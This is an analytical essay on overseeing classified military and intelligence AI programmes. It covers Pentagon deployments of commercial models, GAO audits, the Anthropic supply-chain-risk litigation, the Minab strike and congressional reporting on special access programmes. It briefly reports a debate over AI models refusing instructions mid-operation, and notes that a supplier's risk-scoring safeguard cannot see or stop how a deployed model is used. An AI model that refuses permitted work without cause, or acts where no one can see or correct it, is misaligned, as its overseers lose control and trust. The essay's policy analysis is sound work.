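# Governing AI Development in Classified Military and Intelligence Programmes, and Inferring Its Pace from Observable Results

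## What a classified AI programme is and what its pace means

A classified AI programme is AI work, done by or for a defence or intelligence body, whose existence, methods or results are legally secret. The secrecy can cover only the questions that analysts put to a commercial chatbot, or it can extend to the existence of a whole laboratory. Most public concern is about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Private companies build these and sell most of them openly, so a defence ministry that wants one usually starts by buying one.

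Such programmes raise two questions. The first is whether anyone can govern the work when so few people are allowed to see it. The second is whether an outsider who sees only some of the results, such as an operation or a new system in the field, can tell how fast the programme behind them is advancing. The second question bears on the first because a legislature or foreign government that could infer a programme's speed from its results would have less need for access to it.

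### Four different things under one name

A classified AI programme can take four forms. A commercial model may run on a classified network, or a model may be trained further on classified data. A state may also train its own frontier model in secret, or pay a company to do it. The fourth form is a covert project, meaning AI development that a state hides from other states, especially in breach of an agreement. The public record is good on commercial models, patchy on classified training, and almost empty on secret frontier models and covert projects.

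A company that supplies a commercial model to a classified network has already trained it elsewhere, on its own data. A copy goes onto servers inside the network, where analysts can give it secret documents. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, do not change. The company needs help from other firms to get the copy inside. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was for a time one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. It reached them through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir, which ran the secure platforms, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the underlying cloud.

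The US government publicly acknowledges that companies supply AI for its classified networks. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*, a notice issued on 1 May 2026 by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as suppliers to "Impact Level 6" and "Impact Level 7" networks, which carry secret and more sensitive information. Congress has also legislated on how the intelligence agencies' AI policies apply to publicly available models in classified environments. That provision is covered in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

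The model does not have to be publicly available, though. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had withheld the model from public release because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Outsiders knew that Mythos existed and why Anthropic was restricting it, but most could not try it.

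Further training on classified data is a bigger step, because it alters the model's weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, in which engineers continue training a finished general model on a narrower body of material. The model can then reveal some of the classified material in its answers, so the trained copy must itself be kept secret.

The best public evidence of official interest comes from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes a shared prototype called Chandler. Each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own data. After each round, software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for the next round, so the data never left its home laboratory. Si Hammond, a programme director at the National Nuclear Security Administration,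 which oversees the laboratories, said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets. The article does not say that Chandler's own training data was classified.

A commentary from AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, goes further and asserts that fine-tuning already happens inside air-gapped government laboratories, which have no connection to outside networks. This may well be true, but an assertion in a trade magazine is weaker evidence than a named project would be.

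No government has acknowledged training a frontier model in secret, so as far as the public knows, such a model remains hypothetical. But classification would prevent that acknowledgement, so its absence offers little reassurance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), with a classified annex of "special initiatives". No public information shows whether any of them involves training a large model. Chandler is a government-built model, but it is a pilot project that the laboratories publicised themselves, so it does not show whether a secret frontier model exists.

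Covert projects are hypothetical in the same sense. One kind would breach an international agreement, but no treaty limiting frontier AI development yet binds the major powers. A covert project also differs from an ordinary secret programme because the state would want its rivals to believe that the project did not exist. The Department of War, by contrast, publicly acknowledges that it runs AI on classified networks and hides only the details.

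### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a way for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the plan. Until then, models on classified networks could process secret material to answer questions but did not learn from it. Earlier training contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data.

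Engineers would train a copy of the company's model on classified data in accredited data centres. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right security clearance. The Pentagon planned to first test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The Decoder does not report who would own the trained copy, which matters because that copy would contain both the company's engineering and the government's secrets.

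Developments since then have mostly been in deployment. The May agreements commit the eight companies to providing resources for running their products on classified networks, and the announcement contains nothing about training on classified data. Nvidia's agreement does make such training easier. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, it centres on the company's open Nemotron models, which a customer can inspect and modify. A department with an open model and its own computers could do the training with little help from the developer.

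At the end of August the Pentagon added military versions of two commercial products to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* names them as ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. These are not the product of the March plan. The Pentagon cleared the OpenAI product for unclassified work, as Tucker (2026) noted in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, and a model can suit military users without having been trained on classified data. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) covers the classified side. It quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as telling reporters in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers, following the department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. This figure describes whose models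 are in use, and no public report appears to confirm that training on classified data has begun.

### Level, pace and deployment

People who say that a military is "ahead in AI" or "moving fast" may mean any of several things. Capability level is what a system can do at a given date. Pace is how fast that level rises. If L(t) is the level at date t on some agreed scale, the pace between two dates is the gain divided by the time it took:

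pace = (L(t₂) − L(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

Deployment is a separate matter again: who has the system in hand, and for what work.

A programme can be behind and still be moving faster. Suppose that one index scores both the best public model and the best model in a hidden programme, with these invented results over a year:

| | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 | Pace, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 150 | 156 | 162 | 12 |
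| Hidden programme | 130 | 139 | 148 | 18 |
| Gap | 20 | 17 | 14 | |

The hidden programme trails at every date, but it is closing the gap by six points a year and would draw level three years and four months after the start if both paces held. An observer who stole only one test result, the 148 at month 12, would know that the programme was behind but not that it was catching up, because measuring pace requires at least two dated results.

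Comparing pace also requires an agreed scale, because the choice of scale can reverse the answer. For example, if systems are measured by the length of task they can complete, one might go from 10 hours to 20 in a year while another goes from one hour to four. The first has gained more hours (ten against three), but the second has doubled twice and the first only once. Which is faster depends on whether hours or doublings matter, and that can't be determined from the data.

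Deployment also makes the pace of development harder to infer, because outsiders usually see only deployed systems. Hegseth's January memorandum set a target of fielding the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The public models in the table gain 12 points a year. If a military starts the year running models that are 12 months old and ends it running models that are one month old, its deployed level rises from 138 to 161. That 23-point gain is almost twice the pace of the technology, and 11 of the points come from faster purchasing and approval. Someone watching the armed forces and not the companies would mistake it for a surge in AI progress. The apparent surge ends once the delay is down to a month, because there is hardly any delay left to cut.

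Deployment can also shrink while the level stays the same. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for a time during an export control dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Working conditions also affect how much people get done with AI. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The Department of War's report that more than 1.3 million of its people used GenAI.mil in five months is therefore evidence of reach, but very weak evidence of level. The "speed" in Hegseth's memorandum also mostly concerns deployment, since he told his AI office to measure how quickly projects deploy.

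### Who can see what

Cleared overseers are the officials, inspectors and legislators whose security clearances let them examine classified programmes. They can normally expect to see internal reports, budgets and test results, but a clearance alone does not give them access to special access programmes, which admit only people on a named list. Under the January memorandum, the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering receive monthly updates on the department's AI projects. Both belong to the chain of command that is pressing for speed, so this is management more than independent oversight.

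Cleared officials may even come to know more about commercial models than paying customers do. A June 2026 executive order directed national security agencies to devise classified tests for advanced hacking ability. It also set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can hand over qualifying models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models, but Defense One cautioned that his remarks did not show that the scheme was fully working.

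People without security clearances, including most staff at the companies that supply the models, rely on official statements, leaks, limited congressional testimony and documents released through lawsuits. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the military's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which were obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Even a contract document may not show what was finally agreed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) examines a contract file in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then told the reporter hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording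 and that the final contract omits it. If the public cannot be sure which draft of a contract is in force, it is unlikely to learn a classified model's test scores.

Rival states start from the same public material and add intelligence from spies and from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection. How much these additional sources reveal about AI is secret, but the public material is somewhat informative on its own. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American military AI, uses press releases and news reports to list the eight suppliers, the networks they serve and some of the contract terms. It also cites a remark by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that US forces using Palantir's Maven software had dealt with 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. That figure is an observable result,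 meaning an effect of a programme that an outsider can detect. A rival could reasonably take it as a sign of heavy use. Inferring a capability level from it is much harder, because the same count could come from a better model or from an older one supported by more analysts and aircraft.

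## Why secrecy makes AI harder to oversee

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls AI inside a secret programme a "double black box". Classification keeps outsiders from seeing what the government is doing, and the AI system's complexity keeps even its users from seeing why it gave a particular answer. Deeks argues in an essay for Just Security that each problem makes the other worse. If that is right, giving more people security clearances will not be enough to oversee the system, because nobody can fully explain it.

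### The double black box

Deeks argues that secrecy had already weakened oversight before AI arrived. Voters cannot check decisions they never hear about, so they depend on Congress and the courts to do it. But congressional committees are short of staff and expertise and hindered by politics, and judges largely defer to the executive on national security.

She adds that AI systems are opaque. Users, and even programmers, generally cannot follow the internal steps by which a model reached a recommendation, so an official who relied on the model may be unable to fully explain the decision.

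Her last premise is that the two problems combine. An overseer of secret activity has four main things to find out, and AI makes all of them harder:

| What an overseer needs to know | The difficulty under secrecy | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Was the action legal? | Outsiders may not know that it happened | It may be unclear whether using the tool complied with the law |
| Was it a good decision? | Overseers lack the information behind it | They also cannot easily judge the quality of the tool's predictions |
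| Who was at fault? | Officials' roles are hard to establish | The error may lie with the developer, the data or the user |
| What was the justification? | Officials can cite classification | Officials may not know why the tool recommended it |

Deeks worries that even officials acting in good faith can become careless or all think alike when they work in secret, with nobody from outside there to notice.

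Secrecy generally does make military AI harder to oversee, though there are exceptions. Auditors, lawsuits and freedom of information requests have revealed a good deal, but mostly about which companies supply the AI, on what terms, and which office is supposed to supervise it. Outsiders seldom learn what a classified tool did or how often it was wrong. Judges also vary in how much they defer to the government. In one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, the federal appeals court in Washington declined at an early stage to override the department's judgement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A district judge in San Francisco, in the same dispute, examined the government's evidence closely and called it slim.

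Nobody can fully explain a large model's answer by reading its weights, but testers can still measure how often its answers are wrong. For example, they could show an image-recognition tool 10,000 photographs of known buildings and count the mistakes. Human analysts can't fully explain their judgements either, and they usually leave a less complete record than software that logs every question and answer. Opacity does the most harm in single cases, because testers may know that the tool mislabels 2% of buildings but not why it mislabelled a particular one.

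The combination of secrecy and models that can't explain their outputs is the most important part of the argument, because secrecy keeps outsiders from using the best substitute for an explanation, which is testing. An error rate only holds for conditions like those of the test, so if the real images, targets and procedures are classified, only insiders can run a realistic test. The lack of explanations also makes oversight harder for inspectors with full clearance. An inspector reviewing a mistaken strike might find that a model scored the building as a likely command post. The inspector could ask a human analyst for reasons, but to examine a model's score would want to rerun the same inputs and vary them, which requires the same version of the model. A department that wants new commercial models in the field within 30 days of release may have replaced that version long ago without keeping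 a copy.

The double black box is the default, but agencies could make it much less opaque without declassifying anything. They could keep old model versions, log their use and let cleared outsiders run tests.

So far outsiders have done little testing of this kind. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) searched for published work that evaluates AI on foreign policy tasks, which they take to include crisis response and the use of force. They screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 relevant papers. The search could have missed studies whose abstracts used other words, and it could not count evaluations that governments keep secret.

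Pozniak and Sania attribute this partly to incentives. States do not want to reveal which tasks they give to AI, and suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons to keep quiet about failures. The most consequential uses are therefore the least visible. Outsiders can't tell how many agencies and allies depend on the same model, or how many would be affected by the same flaw. Their proposed remedies include invented scenarios that stress a system without exposing real secrets, and documents on a model's properties with the sensitive parts removed. Both would help with a model's general weaknesses, but outsiders still wouldn't know how well it works on the real classified task.

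### The military's own interest in reliable AI

One objection to outside oversight is that armed forces already want AI that works. A commander whose software confuses friendly vehicles with enemy ones will lose soldiers, and perhaps the battle. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that responsible AI should be treated as synonymous with operationally effective AI. The Pentagon's policy has long followed similar reasoning, that soldiers will adopt AI faster if they have grounds to trust it.

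An agency's own interest in having systems that work probably keeps more broken ones out of service than any statute does, but it mainly guards against failures that hurt the user. A surveillance tool that sweeps in thousands of innocent people may suit the agency running it, and those people have no say in the testing. This safeguard also depends on someone noticing the failure. Unlike a jammed rifle, a strike on the wrong building can look like a success until someone investigates who was inside.

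People also disagree about what "reliable" means. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court in Washington, in its September 2026 ruling for the Pentagon, took seriously Hegseth's fear that overly constrained models might shut down mid-operation. A commander would see a model that refuses an instruction as a failure, but to someone worried about unlawful orders, the refusal may be the most valuable thing the model does. An army's desire for reliability gives it little reason to want a model that refuses unlawful orders.

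### The audit of autumn 2026

The best public evidence of how far the Pentagon acts on its own interest in reliability comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers the department's "Responsible AI" policy. The policy consists of ethical principles from 2020, six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, and a 2022 plan that turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort, such as building tools and appointing staff. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 AI use cases, meaning specific situations in which it uses AI.

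By April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, according to Military Times. The division responsible for the policy had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council where parts of the department discuss the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

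GAO also surveyed officials working on 10 projects, including tools for finding targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in using their project in the field, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

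The three who did not know are more worrying than the six who had found risks, because a careful team should find risks. Still, ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole department, and the officials' answers were self-reported. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. She also pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum and are not binding rules.

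Another weakness in supervision is that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is responsible both for spreading AI through the department and for overseeing its responsible use. Until August 2025 that officer reported directly to the deputy secretary, but the post is now lower in the hierarchy, under the research and engineering chief. The Responsible AI policy has also changed. It began as a list of limits that the department set for itself, but since Hegseth's January strategy, according to GAO, it has also involved using models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

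Military testing has similar problems. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) covers a GAO review that made 13 recommendations after finding that test policies did not fully follow good practice, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. In 2026 GAO examined the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, which had been reorganised. Congress wanted the office to report on how the change had affected testing, with a deadline 60 days after the 2026 spending law, but it had not done so by May, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office's formal mandate also does not cover one of the fast-track routes for buying weapons. A separate GAO review of AI purchasing found that agencies did not regularly collect and share lessons from earlier purchases, and that officials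 had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals.

GAO studied offices, plans and procedures and did not measure how often the Pentagon's AI systems go wrong, so these findings don't prove that the systems are unreliable. But the objection was that the military's own interest would replace outside oversight. That could happen only if the interest led to staff, tests and follow-up, and these reviews show that it has done so only in part.

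### What the law leaves out

The two best-known European instruments on civilian AI do not cover defence. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private companies as well as public bodies, so a contractor building a targeting system is exempt along with the ministry that ordered it. A system that also has civilian uses remains subject to the Act for those uses, and a military system comes under the Act if it is later used for ordinary policing. European governments wanted the exemption because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

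The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. The convention includes an understanding that these activities will still respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions, but that understanding gives no outside body a right to inspect them.

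Despite these exclusions, the laws of war, human rights treaties and national constitutions still apply to a strike or an interception, whether or not AI was involved. But the exclusions remove duties that would create evidence, such as documenting how a system works, assessing its risks in advance and answering to a regulator. An overseer can still ask whether an action was legal but has less evidence to judge by.

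Until June 2026, the closest American equivalent was the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which Joe Biden issued in October 2024 together with a framework for the agencies. The framework banned some uses of AI, including removing humans from the president's decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For other uses that it classed as high-impact, it required agencies to assess risks and keep an annual inventory. Unusually, it applied to classified systems, though the agencies largely policed themselves.

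On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced that memorandum and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by describing the old document as outdated, weighed down with ideological mandates, and liable to make the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The new memorandum keeps some general commitments. AI must operate within the law, agencies may not use it for unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain accountable. Trump left the detail to later documents, all due by early September: a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, a revised directive on autonomous weapons, and a classified annex that the public will not be able to read.

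The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* accuses the administration of professing support for civil liberties while telling agencies little about how to protect them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead sees the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as a turn towards more caution, after a period in which the administration largely left technology companies alone. Both can be right, because the government has tightened its control over the companies that make the most capable models, while the published limits on its own agencies have become vaguer.

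Congress has added its own rules through the defence act for 2026, which provides for a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Such statutes are harder to undo than a memorandum, which a president can replace by signing another.

### A supplier's contract as a check

Deeks suggests that technology companies could make up for some of what Congress and the courts miss. The companies understand the systems, and the government needs their products, so they can refuse to sell or set conditions on a sale. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how effective such conditions are.

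Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the undisputed history. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, on looser terms than those for the public. It could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

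In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, and the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

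Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He formalised the designation on 3 March.

The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting suppliers restrict lawful military uses of AI. It is partly a democratic argument, since voters choose the government that commands the armed forces and did not elect Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) adds that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over such uses. A unit that has built its plans around a tool needs to know that the tool will be available. But in a secret programme, government lawyers decide what is lawful, and the people who might challenge their reading may never learn of it. Limiting military use to what is lawful is therefore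 only as strong a safeguard as the oversight behind it, and secrecy weakens that oversight.

The courts have so far reached different conclusions about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, because Hegseth used two different laws. Judge Lin struck down the designation under one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she blocked the government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from dealing with the company. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that it did not matter whether the company had good intentions, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen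 LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

As a result, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, while the rest of the government can still buy it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

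Whoever wins, the case has shown how little control Anthropic's conditions gave it once the model was in place. Lin recorded as undisputed that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score, but the safeguard cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The government originally justified the designation largely by claiming that the company had backdoor access to deployed models, but later backed away from that claim.

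A supplier's technical influence comes earlier, during training. The appeals court majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude against certain tasks. This does not contradict Lin's findings, because Anthropic can train a model to refuse before handing it over but cannot watch or adjust the copy afterwards. Refusals are also a poor way to enforce a limit on mass surveillance, because a model asked to summarise one person's messages cannot detect whether the same request is being made for a million others.

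Suppliers now have less room to set conditions. In the June White House memorandum, Trump told agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, warned the appeals court that its ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards at all. This is a prediction from one side of the case, but the incentive is easy to see, since Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

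### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. American forces relied on Palantir's Maven software, part of a project that the Pentagon began in 2017. The software detects and identifies objects in images and video and flags unusual activity for analysts.

Cameron Stanley's count of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day. At a conference that AFCEA covered, he also gave a rate of more than 1,000 a day, which can only describe the busiest days. He compared that rate with the 13 or 14 a day that army doctrine expects of one core fire-support cell, although his figure covered an entire campaign. Even so, 340 a day is about one target every four minutes, around the clock. Unless many people were checking targets in parallel, nobody could have spent long on each.

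One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The cause is much less certain. US officials cited in press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. But Palantir is speaking about its own product, and while the records stay secret, outsiders would see no evidence even if the software was at fault.

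Claude's role in the strike is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei, asked about the strike, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but it is believable that he did not know, because the undisputed facts in Judge Lin's order show that his company cannot directly see what the department does with its models. Claude could have summarised old reports about the site, helped to rank it among other targets, or played no part. Only someone with access to the military's records could find out which.

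Even with better visibility, Anthropic might not have had grounds to object. Its contract prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but if a person approved the strike, as Amodei's account implies, a model could have supplied the bad information behind it without anyone breaching the contract.

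## Oversight by people cleared to see the programme

Congress can demand military records that the public cannot see. Its main tool for special access programmes is section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which requires the defence secretary to tell a small group of legislators which programmes exist, what they cost and when their secrecy changes.

### What the Pentagon has to report

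The reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate, and to the appropriations subcommittees on defence. A new programme cannot start until the secretary has notified these committees and 30 days have passed. The committees can use that time to ask questions or start drafting a ban on funding, but they get no vote on whether the programme starts.

The secretary must submit two annual reports. The first, due by 1 February, covers new programmes. For each one, the secretary must justify the special secrecy, estimate the total cost and identify existing programmes with similar technology or a similar mission. The second, due by 1 March, covers every programme in the budget and gives a short description of each, its main milestones, its cost in each past year and its expected cost for several years ahead. The secretary must also normally give 14 days' notice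 before changing a programme's classification or making its secrets public.

The secretary can use a waiver to leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. The secretary must decide case by case and give the missing information, along with the reason for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. That is at most 12 legislators, even counting the subcommittees separately. The waiver does not remove the 30-day wait.

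The annual reports may no longer be compulsory. Both requirements ended on 31 December 2021, according to a note in the Code. It is unclear whether a later law revived them. This does not affect the 30-day wait. Congress has also barred the secretary from cutting off access that the committees had when the 2022 defence act became law, according to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, §119a*.

Section 119a requires similar reports on programmes that the Pentagon protects with different restrictions, called alternative compensatory control measures. Another part of the U.S. Code applies to secret programmes in parts of government that the other reporting laws don't cover, and forbids any spending on them until the agency head has briefed congressional leaders. Congress needed these extra laws because a reporting duty tied to one kind of secrecy doesn't apply to programmes that use another.

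### The fight over the stealth bomber

The reporting system grew out of a dispute over the B-2, the first American stealth bomber. According to Collier's *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (2026), the Pentagon imposed strict secrecy on its radar-evading aircraft from 1977, and at first only eight members of Congress knew about them. Senator John Glenn warned Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger that hiding the bomber's cost was eroding support for it in Congress.

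According to Maroni's *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget* (1989), the House Armed Services Committee calculated that spending on secret programmes had risen eightfold between 1981 and 1986, with much of the money going to the bomber and a cruise missile. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) reported that the Pentagon could not determine how many special access programmes it had because, citing security, it kept no complete list.

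The Pentagon objected that telling more legislators would make leaks more likely. It also argued that an adversary could learn from a budget figure alone which field of research had produced a breakthrough. Maroni thought this argument might be valid for programmes whose existence was secret, but found it less convincing for the B-2, which the government had already acknowledged.

Congress combined three amendments in the defence act of 1987. Barbara Boxer's amendment required a list of existing programmes and notice of new ones, Lowell Weicker's required annual reports on costs and milestones, and Les Aspin's required detailed cost reports on the B-2 and two other programmes. Congress added the 30-day wait in 1990.

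In December 1988 the Air Force published an estimate of $516 million per B-2 bomber, which it raised to $532 million six months later. It had planned to buy 133, but Congress had authorised only six by the time of GAO's *Status of the B-2 Bomber Program* (1990). GAO attributed the rising cost partly to starting manufacture before the design was complete. GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1997) put the total cost of 21 aircraft at about $44.7 billion, or $2.1 billion each. The price per aircraft rose so steeply partly because the cost of development was spread over a much smaller fleet. Disclosure allowed legislators to argue about the price in public, but it can't account for all the cuts to the fleet, because the end of the Cold War also made them easier.

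The new rules did not always produce adequate reports. GAO (1993) concluded that a B-2 cost report did not meet the law's requirements. The Pentagon disagreed, pointing to 758 pages of supporting material, and never revised the report. Supervision inside the Pentagon was also uneven. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) found that the Air Force and Navy did not routinely file required reports on their secret programmes. The number of contracts that removed the usual security inspectors from a supplier's site had grown from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987. But the number of Pentagon audit and inspection agencies reviewing such programmes had risen from two to eight since 1978, and GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) reported that oversight had increased.

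### Why a model is harder to follow than a bomber

The duty to notify Congress before a programme begins would work for AI too, since a committee can't ask about a project it doesn't know exists. The annual reports suit a bomber better than an AI model. The B-2 had a budget line, a factory, a prototype and a first flight, and each gave legislators a chance to ask whether the work should continue. Engineers can copy an AI model onto another network and replace it with a better one within weeks, so an annual report may come too late for legislators to question either step.

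Replacing the model inside an existing programme does not create a new programme, so it does not trigger the 30-day wait. If a programme changed models every two months, one annual report would have to cover six models, and most would be out of use before the committees read it. The cost figures might not reveal the changes either, because the existing contract could cover the upgrades. Section 119 also applies only to special access programmes, so a commercial model on an ordinary secret network could help choose targets without appearing in these reports.

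Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a reporting schedule that fits AI better. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, or whenever the effective computing power used in training (adjusted for more efficient training methods) grew by a set amount. In the paper these reports go to the project's own leaders and auditors, but Congress could require reports to its committees on the same triggers.

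Reports matter less if the committees cannot withhold money. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Faces a Growing Blind Spot in the Pentagon's Expanding Budget* covers a complaint by Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending. In April 2026 he objected that the administration was paying for several major programmes through a special budget bill that bypasses annual appropriations. The Pentagon planned to obtain $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion request this way. Calvert's examples were mostly missile defence and space systems, but an AI programme funded the same way would also escape his subcommittee's yearly review.

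### Three older ways to watch secret work

Congress has tried other ways of overseeing secret technology. From 1946 to 1977, a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, supervised nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear power. Inspectors general audit and investigate agencies from within, and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Whistleblower channels let employees and contractors report dangers or wrongdoing with some legal protection.

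| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Inspectors general | Whistleblower channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The nuclear agency had to keep it fully informed | Wide access to records, though the defence secretary can refuse it | Whatever the employee already sees |
| Technical skill | Permanent specialist staff | Strong in auditing, weak in AI | Often high, because the employee may have worked on the system |
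| Power to stop work | Strong influence over laws and money | None | None |
| Independence | Outside the executive, but keen on nuclear expansion | The president can dismiss them | Depends on protection from retaliation |

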